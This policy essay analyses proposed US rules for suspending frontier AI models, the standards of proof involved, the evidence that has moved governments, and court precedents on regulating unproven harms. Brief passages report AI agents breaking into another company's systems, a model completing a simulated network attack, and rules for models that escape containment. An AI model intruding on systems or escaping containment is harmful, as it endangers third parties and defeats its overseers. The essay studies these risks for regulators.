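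Critics also object that evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence, and that the department couldn't set standards for them later. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, notes that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge could presumably do so anyway, since the order is meant to prevent that harm, but the company could use the omission to argue otherwise. Hashim says the draft does have better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

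### "Foreseeable" and "imminent" without a track record

In ordinary negligence law, a harm can be foreseeable even if it has never happened. It is usually enough that a reasonable person would have expected that kind of harm. AI developers have warned about biological weapons for years, so they could hardly claim that an attack was unforeseeable. But if a published warning is enough, the risk from almost every strong model is foreseeable. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act also require the risk to be "material", but none of them sets a probability threshold. A judge could call a 0.3% annual risk immaterial because the probability is low, or material because so many people might die.

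"Imminent" is harder to apply. If it means that a catastrophe is about to happen, the government could almost never prove it for a biological attack. Even the 1.05% annual risk in Righetti's scenario comes to only about 0.26% over the 90 days of a final order. A judge who required a catastrophe to be more likely than not during those 90 days would refuse the order.

The FRONTIER Act suggests a different reading, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which requires only the risk to be near, not the catastrophe itself. A model that already gives novices material help with a pathogen could therefore qualify even if no attack was likely for years. The Secretary would have to show that the model gives this help, and uplift studies and red-teaming can provide evidence of that. But a court might hesitate to adopt this reading, because any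 risk from a model already in use is a present one, so the word "imminent" would add little.

Workplace safety law offers a compromise. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before normal enforcement can remove it. Applied to AI, this test would depend on whether a slower remedy would come too late. A company's plan to publish a dangerous model's weights would probably qualify, because nobody can recall the copies. The government's case would be weaker if the model ran only on the company's own servers and the company could add a safeguard within a day.

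Cyber cases should be easier to prove because some of the evidence is direct. If agents are already inside another company's systems, as OpenAI's were in July, a judge can see that the danger is present. The government would still have to show that the harm could reach 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the July incident fell far short of that.

### Should a judge decide first?

The best argument for judicial control is what happened on 12 June 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock says that, whether or not the decision was wise, the government relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. A Secretary who can suspend a model could also threaten to do so for political reasons, and under the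 FRONTIER Act no judge could review the evidence for up to 45 days.

After the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. He agreed that the standard mustn't be so high that nobody can use the power when it's needed. He compared the procedure to those for workplace and chemical safety emergencies, where a court can act quickly. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length.

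Mowshowitz replies that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He also points out that the government may know little about a model except what the company's chosen evaluator reports. Requiring the department to build a separate case, and giving the evaluator's view no special weight, would further weaken the government's position.

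Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously, and both he and Cimino want courts to review orders quickly. They mainly disagree about whether the model should stay available in the meantime. There is a good case for stopping the model first, because a missed danger could be much worse than a short suspension. The case for preventing judges from seeing the evidence for six weeks is much weaker, particularly when the official who issued the order also decides the hearing.

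The FRONTIER Act would stop every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. By Hashim's account, Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Cimino said the draft left the government's other national security powers and export controls in place.

### Where the two proposals stand

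The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). As of 17 September, no AI bill that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

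No member of Congress has introduced Anthropic's draft as a bill. Cimino described it as discussion language for a few congressional offices. Anthropic said the draft's wording on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that it would revise that wording. Cimino said the new version would make it clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He was also open to changing the casualty and damage figures, but didn't promise to give up court approval.

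The FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. King reads this ambiguous provision as covering new state rules, while Hashim thinks it would also override the three existing state laws. If Hashim is right, developers in those states would have to meet only the federal standard of proof.

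The table compares the laws with the two proposals.

| Law or proposal | Who has to show what | How convincingly | Who decides a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | The developer shows the AI Office that it tested the model and that the remaining risk is acceptable | Up-to-date methods and a safety margin; a "serious and substantiated concern" lets the Commission require safeguards | The Commission, then the EU's courts |
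| California's SB 53 (in force) | The developer publishes a framework and follows it; the attorney general has to prove a violation | Normally "more likely than not" | A state court |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California, with some rule-making by the state's financial regulator | Normally "more likely than not" | A state court |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California; from 2028 an auditor also checks compliance | Accepted auditing practice for audits; normally "more likely than not" in court | A state court |
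| FRONTIER Act, regular assessments (proposed) | A very large developer satisfies a licensed IVO that its safeguards are adequate | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, in the IVO's professional judgement | The IVO, under the Commerce Department's supervision |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (proposed) | The Commerce Secretary shows that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | "Adequate evidence" if the company asks for a hearing | The Secretary, then a federal court that defers to reasonable decisions |
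| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | The Commerce Department shows a court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent | Enough to persuade a judge who gives the department no deference | A federal court, before any suspension |

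## What evidence has moved governments?

Governments have acted on AI hazards without proof that a catastrophe is likely. They have relied mostly on what AI companies reported about their own models. In the United States, evidence about computer security has changed federal policy more than evidence about biology has. Officials rarely say which finding persuaded them, so observers often have to infer it from the timing.

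### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. In summer 2024, Zoe Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose it, claiming there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). Newsom vetoed the bill that September and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

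Casper and colleagues present the two statements as examples of one position, but Lofgren and Newsom wanted different kinds of evidence. Lofgren wrote in her letter that evidence of the harm was missing. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He wanted rules informed by an analysis of what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving. Tests of models could provide the analysis Newsom wanted, but only an attack, or something close to one, could fully provide the evidence Lofgren found missing.

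The evidence at the time suited opponents of the bill, since the uplift studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed later that year had found no statistically significant effect. Large AI companies had also opposed the bill. Their opposition may have mattered more than the science, but Newsom didn't give it as a reason.

### The California report of June 2025

Newsom then asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should regulate AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took a broad view of what counts as evidence. The science of testing AI isn't mature enough for regulators to insist on randomised trials, as they can in medicine, so the report also accepted simulations, attempts to make models misbehave, and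 comparisons with past technologies. It pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

The evidence in that example is stronger than the evidence for AI hazards. Physicists can calculate a bomb's effects from well-tested laws, but no tested theory connects a model's score on a virology exam to the number of people who could make a pathogen. The example does show that a prediction can be good evidence, though how good depends on the theory behind it.

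The report also listed what had changed since the veto. In February 2025, Anthropic said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and in May it applied them to Claude Opus 4. In April, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Almost all of this evidence came from the companies, with the main exception being o3's result on the Virology Capabilities Test.

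Officials who depend on such disclosures see what the companies choose to test and publish. To address this, the report recommended a "trust but verify" approach with more disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, but it didn't endorse any particular bill.

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which contains several of these measures, and his office described the law as responsive to the report. SB 53 also requires much less of companies than SB 1047 did, so he might have signed a similar bill in 2024 even without better evidence.

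### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of the most capable models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order "a marked change from his largely hands-off approach to AI". It asks developers to voluntarily let the federal government examine certain models before release. Burg and Worcester (2026) report that an assessment of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" determines whether the order covers it. According to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), agencies had until 1 August to design the reviews.

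The order's stated concern was therefore cyberattacks. The timing suggests that test results from that spring influenced the order, because Britain's AI Security Institute had just reported that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network. The break-in at Hugging Face can't have been the reason, because it happened later, in July.

Officials talked more about competition than danger when discussing the order's terms. Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but cancelled the event. He said the United States was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", PBS reported. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The draft had given the government up to 90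 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows 30. No one appears to have published a reason to think that 30 days is long enough to find a dangerous ability, and the Active Site trial alone took eight weeks.

Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration puts the burden on companies to show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. The May draft and the final order both ruled out mandatory licensing, so the cyber evidence was enough for the government to ask for access, but not to require it. A voluntary review needs little justification because a company can decline it, but the government may therefore learn least about the models it most needs to examine.

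### Evidence too dangerous to publish

The cryptography disclosure of December 2026 led to much faster action. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank logins, private messages and state secrets secure. On 2 December, the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, and two other federal agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed "discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*).

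Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new post-quantum standards.

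A researcher can safely test an attack on a code by using it on messages written for the purpose. The danger comes from publishing the method, because others could then use it on real messages. A few trusted people can therefore check the finding thoroughly, which nobody can do with a claim that a model would help a novice make a pathogen.

The NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, provided some confirmation. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms.

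The NCSC's statement makes a mistake or a publicity stunt much less likely, because the NCSC employs specialists and has no obvious reason to advertise an American company's models. However, it works closely with the NSA, so it is less independent than a university team with no ties to either. How the NCSC reached its view also matters, since rerunning an attack is a stronger check than reading somebody else's analysis.

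The public also can't tell from the word "valid" how bad the problem is. Cryptographers may call a method broken when any attack is faster than trying every key, even if nobody could carry it out. An attack that cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ would be a serious result, but a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell a weakness like this from one that a well-funded government could exploit next year.

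They have to guess, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several attempts. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said it had been briefed, advised people to assume that both main methods of protecting today's web are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance told operators to remove. He inferred that the discovery may be a way to attack one common type of elliptic-curve cryptography without a quantum computer. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, says that, as he understands it, the people who know the answer are sworn to secrecy. He worries that everyone else will rush into expensive upgrades that could take important systems offline.

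In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Their view was reasonable given what was public, but the relevant evidence was secret, so people could infer little about the danger from the lack of public evidence.

Outsiders also have to trust the organisation that holds the secret. The NSA protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes, so it may sometimes prefer a weakness to stay hidden. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. He also wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government instead of the NSA.

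A network operator who doubted the government's secret finding could still follow its advice, because quantum computers had already given organisations a reason to change their cryptography. Trump had signed a separate order in June to speed up this change.

Restrictions on research are harder to justify with secret evidence. On 6 December Reuters reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to the story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at any significant finding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian replied that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math"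 and that foreign companies would do the research instead.

A pause may give defenders time, but it also stops the work of the people best placed to find the next weakness before an attacker does. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results. Because the finding is secret, people outside this small circle can't judge whether it warrants such measures.

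The reporting standard McCaslin and colleagues proposed for biological tests also relies on statements from independent bodies that have seen the secret details. The cryptography case suggests that such a statement can establish that a finding is real. The statement would also have to give some idea of how severe the finding is and how the body checked it for outsiders to be able to judge the response.

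### The evidence dilemma

The California report quotes the "evidence dilemma" from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which warned that waiting for more evidence could make a risk impossible to reduce if AI abilities advance suddenly.

The 2026 edition keeps the dilemma, but its evidence on the two hazards differs. In biology, it says that models can give expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles still hold attackers back. In cybersecurity, attackers already use AI, and the main uncertainty is whether they or defenders will gain more. The edition came out in February, before the summer's intrusions, so it understates what is now known about cyber risk, but its description of biological risk is still about right.

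### The case for waiting for demonstrated risk

One response is to regulate only demonstrated risks. Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to putting a probability on the risk from AI that matches human abilities, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". A group of seventeen researchers took a more moderate view and asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies.

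There are good reasons for governments to wait for stronger evidence before regulating. Nobody can check the forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics, and the experts who made them disagreed widely. Bad rules can also be hard to remove, and blocking harmless biology holds back medicine. But nobody can run the trials that would directly measure marginal risk for the most dangerous work, so governments that wait for that measurement could wait indefinitely.

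### Casper and colleagues' reply

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that too high a standard leads policymakers to systematically neglect some risks, because companies publish selectively, some effects are much easier to study than others, and unprecedented disasters have no track record to study. They give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes in nine attempts are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28%.

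They also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The paper prints these statements beside a passage from Lofgren's letter, without names, and invites readers to guess which is which.

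The comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong for AI. Tobacco was already killing large numbers of people, and researchers could count the deaths. No such count exists for AI-enabled biological attacks. A list of dangers that industries wrongly denied also leaves out warnings that turned out to be exaggerated. Unlike tobacco companies, AI companies have often publicised the danger of their own products. The California report also uses the tobacco and oil industries as examples, but says it isn't attributing their motives to AI companies. It draws the narrower lesson that governments shouldn't let an industry control the evidence about its own products.

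Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had business ties to AI that their article didn't originally disclose. The article later noted only that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. Two of the five, Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report, which recommended that companies disclose more.

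### How the possible loss changes the proof required

Both sides can agree that a larger possible loss justifies a precaution at a lower probability and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would certainly prevent a particular disaster. It is worth having if the annual probability of the disaster is greater than the cost divided by the loss, which is 10% for a loss of $10 billion, 1% for $100 billion and 0.1% for $1 trillion.

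However, people disagree about the probability by more than this. In Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. If the outbreak would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss at 0.005% is $50 million a year, a twentieth of what the safeguard costs. At 1%, it is $10 billion a year, ten times the cost. Sound reasoning would therefore lead the first group to reject the safeguard and the second to want it.

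Safeguards are also rarely perfect. If this one prevented only a tenth of such disasters, the probability of disaster would have to exceed 1% instead of 0.1%. Even someone who is sure that the loss would be enormous therefore needs evidence about how likely the disaster is and how much of that likelihood the safeguard would remove.

### Rules that produce evidence

A middle position is to start with rules that would help settle such disagreements. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what a developer may do, from *process* rules, which govern how it does its work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because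 the rule would improve that understanding.

Their 15 suggestions include registering the largest models with the government, having both the company and outsiders assess risks, monitoring models after release, and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one. California's SB 53 has since made several of the suggestions law for large developers in that state.

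Cheap rules are also easier to justify. If a reporting requirement costs $10 million a year, then even somebody who puts the risk of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.005% should accept it if it would cut that risk by more than a fifth. It might not cut the risk that much, since a report prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it, but sceptics and worried people are far more likely to agree on a $10 million rule than on a $1 billion one.

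Some companies may object that reports would lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the point of collecting it. They also note that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. A voluntary system therefore tends to produce less evidence of danger than companies have, and a legal duty to keep records would counteract this.

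The main weakness of the middle position is that a disaster could happen while the evidence is still coming in. Reports can also be empty, as with xAI's cursory safety framework, and experts may read the same reports differently. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, makes this last point in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). He says that AI has no established way to form a scientific consensus and proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, take this on. His model is the UN's climate panel, which uses standard terms for degrees of likelihood and records disagreements. But the panel has produced six main assessments in 37 years, and AI models go out of date in months. Casper and colleagues would also worry about the venue, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023.

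### Agreeing in advance what would be enough

Officials can also decide beforehand which evidence would make them act. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Raj Panjabi describes how this worked in 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. His team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would trigger an emergency response. The team checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases, and didn't alert the president. Panjabi writes that the trigger kept them from dismissing a real emergency or escalating a false one.

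Panjabi thinks AI policy lacks such triggers. On 6 October 2026, Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal monitoring, independent assessment and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objects that it leaves companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He would prefer to name specific signs and attach a response to each. For example, if AI were proven to have substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous biological work, he would want companies that sell synthetic DNA and laboratory services to screen more widely.

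AI triggers would be harder to apply than the one for bird flu. Epidemiologists know how to look for transmission between people, and hospitals already collect the data. Nobody routinely measures how much experience a novice needs, and the one large laboratory trial was inconclusive. To make a trigger useful, governments would have to specify how large an effect counts as "substantial", what kind of trial could show it, and what officials should do if the trial is inconclusive, which is the most likely result.

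## How have courts judged harms that had not yet happened?

For decades, American and European courts have let regulators restrict products before anyone could prove the products caused harm. Judges have mostly asked whether the regulator looked at the evidence and explained its decision. Private people who went to court predicting a catastrophe have done much worse. These cases were about lead, nuclear waste, bacteria and particle physics, but a judge reviewing an order to suspend an AI model would probably start from them.

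### How much proof may a regulator act on?

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years. The Clean Air Act let the agency control any additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Nobody disputed that lead is toxic in high concentrations, or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food and old paint, which made the effect of cars very hard to isolate. Makers of lead additives argued that the law required proof of actual harm.

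In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the majority of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., explained why that proof was so hard to get. The feared effects might take a lifetime to appear, and everyone breathed some lead, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Researchers could have got answers sooner by giving people higher doses, but "considerations of decency and morality" limited such experiments.

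The judges upheld EPA's rule by five votes to four. They held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can justify action. A developer reasons the same way when it adds safeguards to a model that is probably safe. Under a precautionary law, an agency facing uncertain evidence doesn't need "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". It may rely on trends, imperfect data and suspected connections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

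The majority drew on *Reserve Mining*, a 1975 case about a company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, a source of drinking water for nearby towns. Only an unproved medical theory suggested that swallowing the waste caused cancer. Another appeals court ruled that this was enough to make the company stop, but gave it a reasonable time to do so because the risk was somewhat remote. EPA had also phased in its lead limits. By the same logic, a judge might accept weaker evidence for a temporary limit on a model's riskiest uses than for a permanent ban.

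An agency's freedom also depends on the wording of its law. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that another section of the Clean Air Act covered only pollutants with an actual "adverse effect" on health. Under that section, EPA would have had to show harm.

The Supreme Court was stricter in 1980. Benzene, an industrial chemical, can cause leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, reasoning that no exposure to a carcinogen is known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), even the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best".

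In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down OSHA's new limit on workplace benzene exposure. The leading opinion, no part of which had more than four votes, held that OSHA first had to show that the existing exposure posed a "significant risk". It said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance from breathing gasoline vapour significant. OSHA didn't need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions, but it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

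Under that requirement, the agency must show that a significant risk probably exists, but the harm can be unlikely. In Righetti's scenario for GovAI, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. That gives each person a roughly one in 15,000 chance of dying this way over a 45-year working life, which falls in the wide gap between the Court's two examples. OSHA could at least extrapolate from workers who had developed leukaemia, whereas Righetti had to guess how many people would attempt an attack. OSHA later did the calculations the Court wanted and readopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

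In another case, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, had predicted safety. It told the boards that license power plants to assume that permanent storage of highly radioactive waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although nobody had built such a store. McChesney (1983) reports in *Vermont Yankee Revisited* that the D.C. Circuit faulted the NRC for not allowing for the uncertainty. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the NRC was making predictions within its own field at the frontiers of science, where judges should generally be most deferential. The NRC's open discussion of the uncertainties also helped its case.

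Judicial deference therefore protects whoever has the power to decide. Courts upheld both EPA's decision to act on uncertain evidence of harm and the NRC's assumption, also based on uncertain evidence, that no harm would occur. They might also uphold both an official's decision to suspend an AI model and another official's decision, after studying the same evidence, to leave it alone.

Courts now defer less to agencies on what a law means. The D.C. Circuit gave great weight to EPA's reading of "will endanger", but in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret laws themselves. A judge would now interpret a phrase such as "imminent catastrophic risk" independently, but would still usually defer to an agency's scientific predictions. Congress could remove that deference too, as Anthropic's draft bill would.

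### The European line between supported and hypothetical risk

In December 1998 the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Doctors also used these drugs, and officials feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to people. Pfizer, the only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. It could cite the EU's own scientific committee, which had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the alarm, and had said that the Danish data didn't justify a ban.

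The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002 (Segnana, 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). The *precautionary principle* lets an authority act against a risk before science has established it. The court held that the authority doesn't need conclusive evidence, but can't rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Experts must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the available data allow, and the political institutions then decide how much risk society should accept. The institutions may reject their experts' opinion if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. In this case, several studies, including a Danish one on live rats, were enough to show that the risk was more than conjecture.

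Alpharma lost a similar case on the same day, although the committee had never assessed Alpharma's drug, bacitracin zinc. The court let the EU rely on the committee's opinions about the other antibiotics and on international reports about resistance. AI developers reason similarly when they judge a new model partly by its predecessor.

The EU's AI Act seems to make the same distinction when it requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can order new safeguards. A warning with no tests behind it probably wouldn't support such a concern, but expert-level virology scores and evidence from laboratory trials probably would support one about biology, even though they don't show that an attack is likely.

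Opponents of a product can also use the precautionary principle to challenge a regulator's approval of it, which is why *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* calls the principle both a "shield" and a "sword". In 2007 Sweden persuaded the same court to annul the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the principle already obliges every state to regulate AI under international law, but no international court appears to have held this.

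### Must an agency study a remote disaster first?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires US federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. An agency can begin with a short environmental assessment, but must write a full impact statement if the effects may be significant. NEPA doesn't stop the agency from going ahead, however bad the effects are.

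In the early 1980s, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to treat potatoes and other crops with bacteria they had altered to protect plants from frost. This would have been the first deliberate release of genetically engineered organisms into the environment. The experiment itself was the possible hazard, because stopping it would not remove any bacteria that had already spread. The university needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had identified the spread of such organisms as a danger in a 1976 study.

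NIH's advisers backed the proposal by seven votes to five, then by 19 to none after the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one. The minutes covered the spread of the bacteria in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' application, according to which few living cells would travel and natural processes would limit their survival. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit kept the experiment on hold until NIH properly assessed what those few cells might do. NIH couldn't just reply that the effects were unknown, because great uncertainty is one of the reasons for doing a full study. The court lifted a wider ban on approving other releases.

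The judges never decided whether the bacteria were dangerous. EPA later reviewed a company's plan to test similar bacteria, consulted outside scientists, and found that small trials posed no hazard. A court upheld the company's permit in March 1986, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). The first releases took place in 1987, after the lawsuit had led to a delay and a better assessment.

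A terrorist attack is harder to study because it depends on what somebody decides to do. In 2001 the owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California asked the NRC for permission to store used fuel there, and a local group wanted the environmental review to cover terrorism. The NRC refused, saying that an attack was too far removed from the licensing decision, that nobody could determine the risk, that NEPA didn't require a worst-case analysis, and that security secrets didn't belong in a public review.

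In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the NRC's reasons for not studying the consequences of a possible attack. The court noted that the NRC was already conducting a full review of its security, which was hard to reconcile with its claim that an attack was remote and speculative. The court also found that the NRC could study likely types of attack and their consequences without quantifying the probability, and that the group hadn't asked for a worst-case analysis. The need for secrecy might limit what the NRC published, the court held, but didn't excuse it from doing the study.

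The plant's owner asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief, *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*, lists among its questions whether an agency must consider a risk that isn't "sufficiently quantifiable to be meaningful". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2009 the Third Circuit, another appeals court, ruled that the NRC did not have to study a terrorist airstrike on a plant in New Jersey, and Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) noted that the two appeals courts now disagreed. The Third Circuit reasoned that the attackers, and the authorities who control the airspace, stood between the NRC's licence and any harm. An AI developer could similarly argue that it isn't responsible for harm caused by a terrorist who misuses its model.

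The Diablo Canyon group won a supplementary assessment from the NRC but had little influence over it. The NRC again found no significant impact. The group asked to examine the secret security information in a closed hearing, but the Ninth Circuit denied its petition in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). Outsiders therefore had to trust the agency's account of evidence they couldn't see, just as they now have to trust accounts of the cryptography findings.

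The dispute over a biological laboratory at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, followed a similar course. The Department of Energy approved the facility in 2002, and in 2006 the Ninth Circuit accepted the department's environmental assessment except for its failure to consider terrorism. The department then considered a direct attack and thefts by outsiders and by employees, and found no significant impact from any of them. It argued that one more well-guarded laboratory would add little to an outside thief's opportunities, because more than 1,300 American laboratories worked at the same safety level, most with less protection. AI developers make the same kind of marginal-risk argument about information that is already available elsewhere.

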